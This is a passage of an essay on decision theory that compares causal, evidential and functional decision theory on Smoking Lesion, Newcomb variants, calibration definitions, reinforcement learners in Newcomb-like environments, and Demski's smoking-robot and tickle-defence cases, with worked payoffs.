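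In Newcomb's problem, the agent's beliefs about the predictor are accurate whichever procedure we test, because the predictor runs that procedure and forecasts its choice correctly 99% of the time. But in Smoking Lesion, the procedure receives the same decision-point whether or not the agent has the lesion, so it returns the same option. The lesion can therefore correlate with smoking, as the agent believes it does, only if it changes the procedure's input or interferes with its output.

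In the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion gives people a taste for smoking, it changes the inputs to their decision procedure. CDT agents with the taste will smoke and the others won't, so the lesion and smoking really are correlated. But an agent who notices its own taste has already learned whatever it could learn from its smoking. This is the tickle defence of EDT. If the lesion instead interferes with the procedure's output, smoking is no longer entirely the agent's choice. A commenter on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argues that the question is ill-defined if the lesion affects reasoning, because the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies.

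### Murder Lesion

Levinstein and Soares retell a similar case that James Joyce discussed in 2012. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to the country, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A lesion found in 20% of the population steadies people's nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of everyone else shoots, but they always hit.

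These are the percentages we used for smoking, so 66.7% of people who shoot have the lesion, and shooting is worth −30 × 0.667 + 10 × 0.333 = −16.7 under EDT. A CDT agent that starts with a 20% credence that it has the lesion values shooting at −30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 2. As it becomes more confident that it will shoot, it also becomes more confident that it has the lesion, so shooting looks worse. On Joyce's account of deliberation, its credences stop changing when its credence in the lesion is 25%, where both options are worth 0.

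With the stated percentages, this happens when the agent is 32% confident that it will shoot. Levinstein and Soares conclude that CDT agents shoot 25% of the time however strong the correlation is, but that figure is right only when the correlation is almost perfect. In that case, the agents average 0.25 × −30 = −7.5, which Levinstein and Soares count against CDT.

But these beliefs aren't calibrated either. Suppose every CDT agent shoots with probability 32%, whether or not it has the lesion. Then only 20% of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth 2. The agent hesitated because it believed that shooting was correlated with having the lesion, but its own procedure had removed that correlation.

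Levinstein and Soares find the same fault when they put FDT into the problem. FDT's output is fixed once we supply the agent's credences, utilities and graph of what depends on what, so a lesion can't alter it. They think the case is underspecified for FDT, though not for a defender of CDT who believes agents can intervene directly on their acts. But a CDT procedure also returns the same option whenever it receives the same decision-point, so the frequencies are wrong for CDT too.

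They suggest one way to complete the story. Some people have a mechanism that makes them shoot automatically with probability y, and the rest have one that makes them hold fire automatically with probability y. Otherwise, both groups do what FDT recommends. Someone with the lesion has the shooting mechanism with probability x, and someone without the lesion has it with probability 1 − x. FDT's recommendation matters only in the remaining 1 − y of cases, in which 20% of people have the lesion, as before. Recommending "shoot" therefore adds 2 × (1 − y) to the average, so FDT recommends it.

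Even this version can't keep the original statistics. If FDT recommends shooting, people with the lesion shoot with probability 1 − (1 − x)y and the others with probability 1 − xy. Setting these to 80% and 10% gives y = 1.1, which is impossible. If FDT recommends holding fire, y = 0.9 and x = 8/9 give the original 80% and 10%. But FDT changes its recommendation to "shoot", and the percentages rise to 90% and 20%. The average payoff improves from −4 to −3.8, so FDT's advice is good, but the agent needs to be told the new percentages.

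### Two definitions of calibration

In *coherent care* (2026), Demski defines calibration in two ways. Both apply to problems in which the agent has no memory between calls of the procedure, apart from what its current observation contains. Let π be the procedure, and let P(X; π) be the probability that X is true when we put π into the problem.

- **Observation calibration.** Each call comes with an observation o, such as "the agent sees a full box". The agent's credence in every proposition X must equal P(X | o; π). The condition doesn't apply to observations of probability zero.
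- **Subjective-state calibration.** Each call comes with a complete state of belief s. The agent's credence in X must equal P(X | s occurs during the run; π).

The agent's utility estimates must match the problem in the same way. Smoking Lesion fails both tests when the agent uses CDT. Under the stated figures, the agent has 24% credence that it will smoke and 16% credence that it has the lesion and will smoke, but the true frequencies are 100% and 20%.

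The first definition is based on how often X is true when an observation actually happens in the world. The second is based on a state of belief, which can also occur in a predictor's imagination, and it counts those occurrences too.

### The transparent boxes under each definition

Demski's essay tests both definitions on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but it switches between an agent who sees a full box and one who sees an empty box. To avoid confusion, we use only the full-box variant, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million. We again assume that her forecasts are right 99% of the time.

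To make her forecast, the predictor runs the procedure on the decision-point of an agent who sees a full box. In 100 runs we get, on average:

| | Agent would take both | Agent would leave the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the predictor imagines it seeing a full box | 100 | 100 |
| Runs in which it really sees a full box | 1 | 99 |
| Chance that the box is full, given that it really sees a full box | 100% | 100% |
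| Chance that the box is full, given that the state of belief occurs | 1% | 99% |

An agent who sees a full box is certain that the box is full. This certainty matches the third row, so the problem is observation-calibrated for both agents. It doesn't match the fourth row, so the problem isn't subjective-state-calibrated for either, and the mismatch is much larger for the agent who would take both boxes.

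In Demski's repair, the predictor imagines an agent who knows only that the box appears to be full. This agent must have accurate credences about whether the box really is full, so it must allow that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination. The probability it should give to being imaginary depends on how we count. If every occurrence of the state counts equally, an agent who would leave the $1,000 is imaginary in 100 of 199 cases. If we first pick a run and then pick an occurrence within it, the probability is 50.5%. Philosophers disagree about such rules for locating oneself among several possible observers, and Demski considers it a disadvantage that the second definition requires choosing one.

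The repair changes what CDT recommends because the agent may be a simulation, which is also why Wyeth would take one box in the ordinary problem. Suppose the agent cares only about the real player's money, has a credence of 100/199 that it is imaginary, and expects the real player to leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. If the agent is imaginary, leaving the $1,000 causes the chance of a full box to rise from 1% to 99%. This is worth about $979,000, or $492,000 after we multiply by 100/199. If the agent is real, leaving the $1,000 loses $1,000, or about $497 after we multiply by 99/199. So CDT now leaves the $1,000 and averages $990,010, up from $11,000 before the repair.

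The choice of definition therefore affects whether this problem is evidence against CDT. Observation calibration allows problems in which a predictor imagines the agent seeing something that never happens, and these are the problems in which UDT does better than CDT and EDT. Subjective-state calibration gives the agent enough information to choose well after updating on its evidence, but it also makes the agent's credences depend on thoughts of the predictor's that don't affect the outcome. If the predictor imagined the scene nine more times and ignored the answers, an agent that counted every occurrence equally would have to raise its credence in being imaginary from 50% to 91%.

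Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. We can reinterpret essentially any subjective-state-calibrated problem as an observation-calibrated one by treating a change of belief as ordinary updating in a larger space of possibilities. Reinterpreting problems in the other direction seems to require limiting what predictors can do, though Demski is open to the two definitions being equally general. Generality alone gives defenders of CDT no reason to accept observation calibration, since they may regard the extra problems as unsuitable for testing an agent who updates.

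### When a problem is calibrated for only one procedure

We can compare two procedures' payoffs if the problem is calibrated for both. If it is calibrated for only one, Demski thinks we can still criticise that procedure's choice. For the other, it helps to correct the agent's beliefs and run the procedure again. In Smoking Lesion, this gives:

| Agent | Credence in the lesion if it smokes | Credence in the lesion if it refrains | Choice | Payoff it expects | Average payoff |
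|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, population's figures | 66.7% | 5.3% | refrain | −5.3 | −20 |
| EDT, corrected figures | 20% | 20% | smoke | −19 | −19 |
| CDT, population's figures, sure that it will smoke | 66.7% | 66.7% | smoke | −65.7 | −19 |
| CDT, corrected figures | 20% | 20% | smoke | −19 | −19 |

(EDT's corrected figures assume a trembling hand whose slips are unrelated to the lesion.)

The CDT agent's false belief makes it pessimistic but doesn't affect its choice, so we can keep its result. The EDT agent refrains from smoking only because of its false belief, and its 1-point loss disappears once we correct that belief. This comparison therefore doesn't support the usual claim that Smoking Lesion refutes EDT.

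Sometimes no correction is possible, because the procedure can't end up in the situation described. Demski usually counts this in the procedure's favour, since we can't complain about a mistake that will never happen. In the empty-box variant of the transparent boxes, for example, an agent who would take only the empty box never sees one if the predictor is infallible, so it never gives up the $1,000 that a critic might fault it for leaving behind.

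Being unable to reach a situation can also count against a procedure. In the full-box variant with the same predictor, an agent who would take both boxes never sees a full box, because its procedure prevents it. That is the only reason we can't accuse the agent of choosing badly in front of one. So before we count miscalibration for or against a procedure, we should check whether an agent would want to reach the situation that the procedure rules out. Demski also accepts that miscalibration sometimes reflects badly on the procedure.

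A procedure may also make accurate beliefs about itself impossible. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent with two options. The safe option pays 0.5, and the risky one pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option in this problem and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program doesn't choose at random, and the agent knows what each option is worth and takes the better one. If it takes the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so it should have taken the risky one. If it takes the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it should have taken the safe one.

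An EDT agent expects to get 0.5 given that it takes the safe option and 0 given that it takes the risky one, so it takes the safe option and its beliefs are accurate. A CDT agent that is sure its program will choose the safe option thinks that taking the risky one would get it 1, so it takes the risky one, and its belief about its choice turns out false. It could instead remain undecided, with a 50% credence in each option, as Joyce's account allows. But a program that doesn't randomise always returns the same option, so the 50% won't match the frequencies. This time the miscalibration is due to how CDT evaluates its options, not to a critic's bad description.

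### Agents who are mistaken

Real agents are often wrong about themselves and their surroundings, so a decision theory that applied only to calibrated agents would not apply to most people. Lewis wanted advice for agents who lack self-knowledge as well. We can accept this and still require calibration when we compare average payoffs. An adviser can tell a misinformed smoker what follows from her beliefs, but if she then does badly, the cause may be the misinformation rather than the advice.

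Statistics can also become inaccurate when an agent changes its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and the trial may favour careful driving. If the manufacturer then sells a fleet of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut them off. Journeys take longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

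Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that an agent will become calibrated as it gains experience. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds and sees ten heads and ten tails, it becomes 98% confident in the 60% figure. More tosses will almost certainly make it more confident in that false figure, because its prior ruled out a fair coin.

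Demski answers that we should give up calibration only if we replace it with a more realistic account of how agents learn. With such an account, we could work out when a procedure comes to have accurate beliefs about a problem, instead of assuming that it starts with them.

### Agents that learn in Newcomb-like problems

Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners, programs that estimate from experience how much reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The rewards in their problems depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor knows the probability q that the agent takes one box. Taking one box yields an average reward of 10q, and taking both yields 5 + 10q.

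An agent that takes one box with probability q therefore averages q × 10q + (1 − q) × (5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q. The best policy is to take one box every time, which pays 10. But suppose a learner takes one box 99% of the time and both boxes 1% of the time. It finds that one box pays 9.9 and two boxes pay 14.9, so it starts taking both more often, and both rewards fall. By the time it takes both boxes 99% of the time, one box pays 0.1 and two boxes pay 5.1, so it has no reason to switch back.

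Bell and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern. If a learner keeps trying every act, forms accurate estimates and settles on a policy, then each act it takes must be at least as good as the alternatives, given that it has that policy. They call such a policy strongly ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. The learner ends up with accurate beliefs but only half the reward it could have had, so accurate beliefs don't guarantee a good result.

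Accurate beliefs don't always single out one policy. Suppose an agent plays a game against someone who follows the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, and so is always choosing B, since A is worth nothing against someone who always chooses B. Choosing A one third of the time is also ratifiable, because both acts are then worth 2/3.

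Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and gets 10 if Death goes to the other city. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability one half. A learner that always favours the act with the higher estimate, apart from occasional exploration, can't adopt this policy and keeps switching which city it favours. A ratifiable policy always exists when small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the results, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which a common type of learner almost surely never settles on one.

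*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises these problems. Bell and colleagues' environments can respond to what the agent would do if its latest observation were different. An extended environment can respond to what the agent would do after any history, such as one in which it had never received a reward. It does this by training a copy of the agent on the imagined history. The same method makes the predictor in the transparent boxes problem workable, because it can test a copy of the agent on a full box even if the real agent never sees one.

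### Learners that take one box

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard for learners that leads to one-boxing. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The standard has two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
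- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in these tests grows without limit.

Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against an infallible predictor, with rewards in millions of dollars. One hypothesis recommends taking one box and predicts a reward of 1. Whenever the agent tests it, the reward is exactly 1, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Eventually the agent's own estimate of its reward must be at least 1 in every round. Its rewards must then average at least 1, which is impossible if it often takes both boxes and gets 0.001. The agent therefore takes one box in nearly every round.

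By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take the safe option when its own program determines the value of the risky one. It never has to work out what reward the risky option would have given, because the standard refers only to rewards the agent receives. Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such agents. The hypotheses bid in an auction, and each one's record limits how much it can bid. The winning hypothesis chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward.

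Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in simple Newcomb-like problems, while Bell and colleagues' learners take both boxes, as CDT recommends. The difference comes partly from how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues' predictor responds to the agent's action probabilities, so a habitual two-boxer that tries one box at random usually finds it empty. If an agent doesn't randomise, a predictor that can foresee its choices also foresees when it will test one-boxing, and fills the box. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a reinforcement learner, which would learn to take one box if that accuracy were 99%.

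The standard applies only in the long run, so it doesn't specify what an agent should do the first time it meets a predictor. It also allows very different outcomes when agents learn to play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents may learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but may also come close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. So we can't treat one pair's success as typical of agents that meet the standard.

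Infra-Bayesian agents, which build on work by Vanessa Kosoy, are meant to handle the problem of a prior that rules out the truth. They use sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and choose the policy whose worst case is best. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares them with ordinary learners. It also claims that CDT and EDT agents both fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem accurately. Even if this is true of EDT, it doesn't show that an EDT agent's beliefs are miscalibrated, since its probabilities can be right when it doesn't know what causes what.

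Learning can also turn Smoking Lesion into a calibrated problem. Suppose an EDT agent faces it repeatedly, with a new chance of having the lesion each time. If the lesion doesn't affect how the agent explores, the agent will find that it gets cancer in 20% of rounds whether it smokes or not, and it will learn to smoke. But suppose the agent usually refrains, and smokes by accident in 4% of the rounds in which it has the lesion and 0.5% of the rest. Two thirds of its smoking rounds will then end in cancer, compared with 19.4% of the others, so it will value smoking at −65.7 and refraining at −19.4. It will keep refraining, and average about 1 less per round than an agent that always smokes.

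This EDT agent's beliefs match the frequencies, so we can't blame its loss on a false description of the problem. Defenders of EDT can still object that the agent confuses accidents with choices, because if it smoked deliberately, its smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion. The case counts against EDT only if a fair test may use an agent that can't distinguish accidents from choices.

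## Agents that do not know their own motives: the test of evidential decision theory

An EDT agent that can't tell its accidents from its choices may keep refusing a harmless pleasure even though its beliefs match the frequencies. Other agents don't know what they want, or how much they want it. Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means acting to get good news about things you can't control. EDT's defenders reply that an agent who knows its own mind gets no such news from its actions. Most attempts to show that EDT recommends this policy therefore use an agent with limited self-knowledge, and we have to decide whether such an agent is a fair test case.

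### The tickle defence

Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when Newcomb's predictor has put the million in the box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses this example to explain where the defence gets its name. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice tells you nothing more about the box. Philosophers say that the tickle screens off the choice from the contents. If S is a state of the world, A an act and T the tickle, then

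P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Nobody can count on such a convenient signal. But Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. In the case of the smoking lesion, his argument goes as follows:

1. The lesion causes both smoking and cancer.
2. It makes a rational agent smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best.
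3. The agent believes this, and she knows her beliefs and desires.
4. So she already has all the evidence about the lesion that smoking could give her.
5. The lesion is therefore equally probable whether she smokes or not, and EDT lets her do what she enjoys.

We can check this with the earlier figures if we suppose 80% of people with the lesion have a taste for smoking, compared with 10% of everyone else. Someone who notices the taste has a 66.7% chance of having the lesion. If any accidental refraining is unrelated to the lesion, smoking is worth −65.7 to her and refraining −66.7, so she smokes. People without the taste don't smoke. The original statistics therefore stay accurate when everyone follows EDT.

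Richard Jeffrey's version doesn't need a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation. Once she knows those, her act gives her no further evidence.

The defence is a problem for anyone who favours EDT because it recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor bases the prediction on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows them too, the million is equally probable whichever act she chooses, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Eells welcomed this result because he wanted CDT's verdicts without mentioning causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel objected that even when EDT recommends the right act, it does not do so for the right reason.

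### Does deliberation get that far?

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in detail how an agent gets from her first thoughts to her final state of mind. Brian Skyrms showed that an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem may fail to reach the verdict Eells expected.

As in the earlier example with the two bills, the agent leans towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. She has one credence that the box is full given one-boxing, and another given two-boxing. The gap between them closes as she becomes surer of what she will do. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the gap is above 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000.

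Suppose she starts undecided, with a gap of 98 points, so she leans towards one box. The gap narrows as she leans further. When it reaches 0.1 points, the two acts look equally good and she stops. If the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is her credence that she will take one box, she stops when p is 99.97%. She ends up two-boxing only if she was nearly certain at the start that she would.

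Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there. Her act is still correlated with the million, so she can learn more about herself by thinking further. If the gap then narrows even slightly, two-boxing looks better and she starts to favour it. He shows that if the gap keeps narrowing to zero, almost every starting point leads to two-boxing.

The gap may remain if the agent believes that the predictor knows something she could never discover about how she decides. Huttegger accepts that EDT may then recommend taking one box. He says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, because she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects her choice.

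### Lewis's reply

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also tell a partly rational agent what it would be rational to do. Such an agent may face a Newcomb problem because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choices, or because she can't tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts.

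Bas van Fraassen described a prisoner's dilemma in which the players sometimes fail to do what they have chosen, and their slips are correlated. Brad Armendt discusses it in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, pointing out that no amount of knowledge about one's beliefs and desires can screen off this correlation. Suppose each prisoner has decided to confess, each slips 5% of the time, and when one slips, the other does so 80% of the time. With the prison terms we used earlier, an EDT prisoner expects

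- Silence: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years
- Confession: 0.011 × 0 + 0.989 × 5 = 4.95 years

so staying silent looks better, although it can't help him. Arif Ahmed's answer to a similar case about smoking is that the real options are attempts. The other prisoner has a 5% chance of staying silent whichever act this one attempts, so EDT recommends trying to confess. This seems the right answer if a slip is something that happens to an agent after choosing.

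Ignorance of one's desires is harder to deal with. Ahmed suggests that an agent couldn't apply a decision theory without knowing her credences and utilities. Schwarz replies in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that the theory only requires her to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which she can do without knowing her utilities, just as someone can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

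Ahmed also suggests that the agent would discover her desire to smoke as she decided to smoke. Schwarz answers that the discovery comes too late. While she is undecided, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain she will smoke, it is no longer news, but EDT can't assign a value to refraining.

Huttegger would rather compare the best version of each theory and treat whether people can follow it as a separate question. He adds that CDT is also demanding, since an agent may be unable to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. In *coherent care*, Demski reasons from the point of view of a designer, who wouldn't put flaws into an agent on purpose. Even an agent that can't observe its own beliefs and desires should learn from its behaviour over time, and Demski thinks this is enough for the tickle defence.

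### The smoking robots

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to give Lewis's partly rational agent a definite mechanism. A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not.

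| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

Each robot has two parts. One holds its beliefs about the world, including the facts above, but has no information about which type the robot is. The other combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function and picks an act. The first part has no access to the workings of the second, so the robot never gets a "tickle", meaning introspective evidence of its own motives.

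Suppose the robots follow EDT, and that each also smokes with a small probability ε just to explore. Let s be a robot's credence that it is a smoke-lover given that it smokes, and r its credence given that it refrains. A smoke-lover then values the two acts at

- Smoke: 10 − 100s
- Refrain: −100r

and prefers to smoke only if s − r is below 0.1.

If smoke-lovers smoked only to explore, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. The credences s and r would both be 0.5, smoking would be worth −40 and refraining −50, so smoke-lovers would smoke more often. If they always smoked, s would be close to 1 and r close to 0. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and refraining about 0, so they would stop.

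They therefore settle where the two acts have equal value. Nearly all the robots refrain at that point, so r stays at about 0.5 and s must be 0.6. If smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others, s = k/(k + 1), so k = 1.5. With 1,000 robots of each type and an exploration rate of 1%, 15 smoke-lovers and 10 others smoke on a given occasion, so 60% of the smokers are smoke-lovers. Smoking and refraining are both worth −50 to a smoke-lover. The other robots value smoking at −61, so they smoke only to explore.

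The same method works for any share n of smoke-lovers. If n is below 0.9, setting s to n + 0.1 gives

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

If n is above 0.9, s can't exceed n by 0.1. Smoke-lovers instead smoke often enough that refraining becomes good news and r falls to 0.9. Their probability of smoking is then

p = 10 − 9/n

or about 53% when n is 0.95. A commenter who worked out these formulas confirmed them with a simulation.

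A CDT robot holds its credence about its type fixed, because smoking can't change the hunter's list. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 more than not smoking, whatever that credence is. CDT smoke-lovers therefore smoke almost every time and average about −90, while EDT smoke-lovers average −99.85 at a 1% exploration rate. FDT robots would smoke too, since the list doesn't depend on their decision function.

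Letting an EDT robot choose a whole policy when it leaves the factory doesn't help. Demski points out that if the robot hands its later decisions to a CDT program, that choice may itself be evidence of what the robot likes.

This is a better test than the original Smoking Lesion because the EDT robots' beliefs remain accurate when the robots act on them. As they expect, 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers. The problem is therefore observation-calibrated, but it isn't subjective-state-calibrated if we count a robot's preferences as part of its state. Every robot that values smoking at +10 is a smoke-lover, yet it is only 50% confident that it is one.

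### A bad design

Demski admits that this is "simply a bad agent design" and would prefer an example that didn't rely on one. But he also considers it a plausible extrapolation of current AI systems and a reasonable model of people who are unsure of their own values.

We can easily repair the flaw by connecting the two parts so that a smoke-lover knows that it is one. Smoking is then worth −90 to it and refraining −100, so it smokes under either theory and EDT's loss disappears.

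A robot that kept a record of its choices would also eventually learn its type. At the rates above, a smoke-lover smokes about 150 times in 10,000 opportunities and any other robot about 100 times, so the two types' records gradually diverge. The formula for p applies to robots with the same record if we let n be the share of smoke-lovers among them. When that share is 99%, a smoke-lover smokes 91% of the time. This supports Demski's later claim that learning can replace introspection, provided the robot has time to learn before the hunter arrives.

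### Cases where the same ignorance hurts CDT

Johannes Treutlein commented that if we allow robots like these, we can make CDT lose as well. In his variant, the robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoke-lovers enjoy smoking but become terribly sick afterwards, so smoking is worth +10 to them if the hunter destroys them first and −90 if not. The other robots value smoking at −100. Refraining is worth 0 to everyone.

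A smoke-lover that follows CDT has a 50% credence that it is a smoke-lover and will therefore be destroyed. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever have a reason to smoke. Given that it smokes, it is almost certain to be destroyed, so it values smoking at about +10. It smokes, and does better than the CDT robot.

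However, EDT favours smoking only if s is above 0.9, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as the others. If both types smoke only to explore, s is 0.5, and an EDT robot also calculates −40 and refrains. So EDT robots may get stuck at 0, just like CDT robots.

Treutlein traces the trouble in both problems to an inconsistency in the calculation. A smoke-lover allows that it may not be one, but it evaluates even that possibility with a smoke-lover's utility function. It uses information in one part of the formula that it lacks in the other. He suggests that it should weigh each possible type by that type's own utilities:

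EU(a) = P(smoke-lover | a) × EU₁(a) + P(other | a) × EU₂(a)

Here EU₁ is the act's value to a smoke-lover, and EU₂ is its value to a robot of the other type. Both types now do the same calculation, so a robot's choice is no evidence of its type. In Demski's problem, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining is worth −50, so every robot smokes. In Treutlein's variant, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so every robot refrains. EDT and CDT agree in both problems.

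Another commenter thinks CDT was right in Treutlein's variant. A magic sword, for example, might lead good people to heroic deeds, which they value at +10, and make evil people itch for the rest of their lives. A good person who isn't sure she is good assigns −90 to taking the sword if she is evil. If half the people in her society are evil, taking the sword has a value of −40 under CDT, the same figure as before, and leaving it alone does seem sensible. She could infer that she was good if she felt a warm glow at the thought of using the sword well, but the problem rules out this kind of "tickle".

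CDT is harder to defend in the case of a football fan who always forgets which team she supports. When she buys a mug on impulse, she picks her own team's 95% of the time. She now faces a shelf with the mugs of five teams. The right mug is worth 10 to her, a wrong one −10 and no mug 0. CDT holds her credence fixed at 20% for each team, so every mug is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, and she leaves with nothing. EDT takes into account that, given that she buys a particular mug, it is 95% likely to be the right one, so it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.

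For this case to be possible, her forgotten loyalty must influence her choice. It could add a tiny amount to the value she calculates for her own team's mug, enough to break a tie between the five. If she felt drawn to one mug before choosing, she would become 95% confident that it was her team's and buy it, even if she followed CDT. Such a feeling, called a "tickle", can therefore help a CDT agent as much as an EDT agent.

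### Influences that no agent can observe

Better introspection wouldn't reveal everything that affects a choice. A cosmic ray may strike a computer and change the result of its calculation. Suppose this happens once in a million decisions, and that a damaged computer recommends dumping its fuel one time in a hundred, while an undamaged one does so once in a billion. A computer that finds itself about to dump its fuel should be 91% confident that it has suffered damage, and it would do better to shut down.

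EDT can use this evidence because it conditions on the act. CDT treats the damage as an unobserved cause of the act and does not update on the act, so its credence in damage stays at one in a million. But a CDT machine could treat the recommendation as an observation and then choose again, which is close to the idea of a ratifiable option.

Whether the evidence helps depends on the case. The EDT agent described earlier refused a better path because it thought it would take that path only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. A CDT agent would have avoided that mistake. In practice, an engineer would protect the machine by running the calculation three times and taking the majority result. If each run fails independently once in a thousand times, at least two of the three fail about three times in a million. This protects a machine whichever theory it follows, so we learn little about the theory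 from the machine's vulnerability to cosmic rays.

### How much self-ignorance may a fair test include?

Schwarz offers a version of Smoking Lesion that uses a person instead of a robot. A gene causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. An agent without the gene slightly enjoys smoking but doesn't know whether she has it. Suppose 20% of people have the gene, smoking has a utility of 150 for them and 1 for everyone else, and cancer has a utility of −100.

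If everyone follows EDT, everyone with the gene smokes and nobody else does, so the agent is right to think that smokers have the gene. She values smoking at 1 − 100 = −99 and refraining at 0, so she refrains. CDT values smoking at −19 and refraining at −20, so it recommends smoking, which gives her the harmless pleasure. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. It is hard to believe that someone wouldn't notice whether she had an overwhelming desire. Treutlein's objection also applies, since the agent calculates with utilities that only someone without the gene would have.

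In each case, we can measure how much of the result is due to the missing knowledge by giving the agent that knowledge and running both procedures again.

| Case | What the agent doesn't know | EDT | CDT | Either theory, once the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's smoke-lover | Its type | about −100 | about −90 | −90 |
| Treutlein's smoke-lover | Its type | 10, or 0 if it gets stuck | 0 | 10 |
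| Football fan | Her team | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Schwarz's agent without the gene | Whether she has the gene | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The theories tie in every row once the agent knows the missing fact, so these cases give a designer who can supply it no reason to prefer either theory. Lewis's point still applies to an adviser, who may have to help the agent as she is. But the robot cases alone don't show that CDT gives better advice to people with imperfect self-knowledge, because Treutlein's variant and the football fan case favour EDT.

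We can include agents that do not know their own motives in a comparison if we say what keeps them ignorant and impose the same limits on the followers of each theory. Each agent should also treat its uncertainty consistently. Otherwise, it may lose because it relies on a fact in one place and doubts it in another. Demski's robots do not treat their uncertainty consistently, so their losses are weak evidence against EDT.

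The ignorance also mustn't extend to things the agent plainly knows. Another commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* imagined an agent considering a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent starts with a 50% credence in success. At a loss of 10, it can do a calculation that will change this credence to 1% or 99%. Doing the calculation first is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5, while going ahead without it is worth −450.

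The commenter argued that an EDT agent would skip the calculation because it would take its own attempt as a sign that it had already done the calculation and got 99%, which would make the attempt worth 89. Demski replied that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation yet. The commenter conceded having confused acting with computing in the example.

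In *Exploiting EDT*, Benya Fallenstein (2014) looks for a test that doesn't depend on ignorance of one's desires, because an artificial agent would know its own utility function. An EDT investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A reliable researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the investor would pay $100 million on request. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. Once it receives the request, the investor expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. If the researcher never errs, investors who would pay lose $100.2 million on average, while those who would refuse lose $0.6 million.

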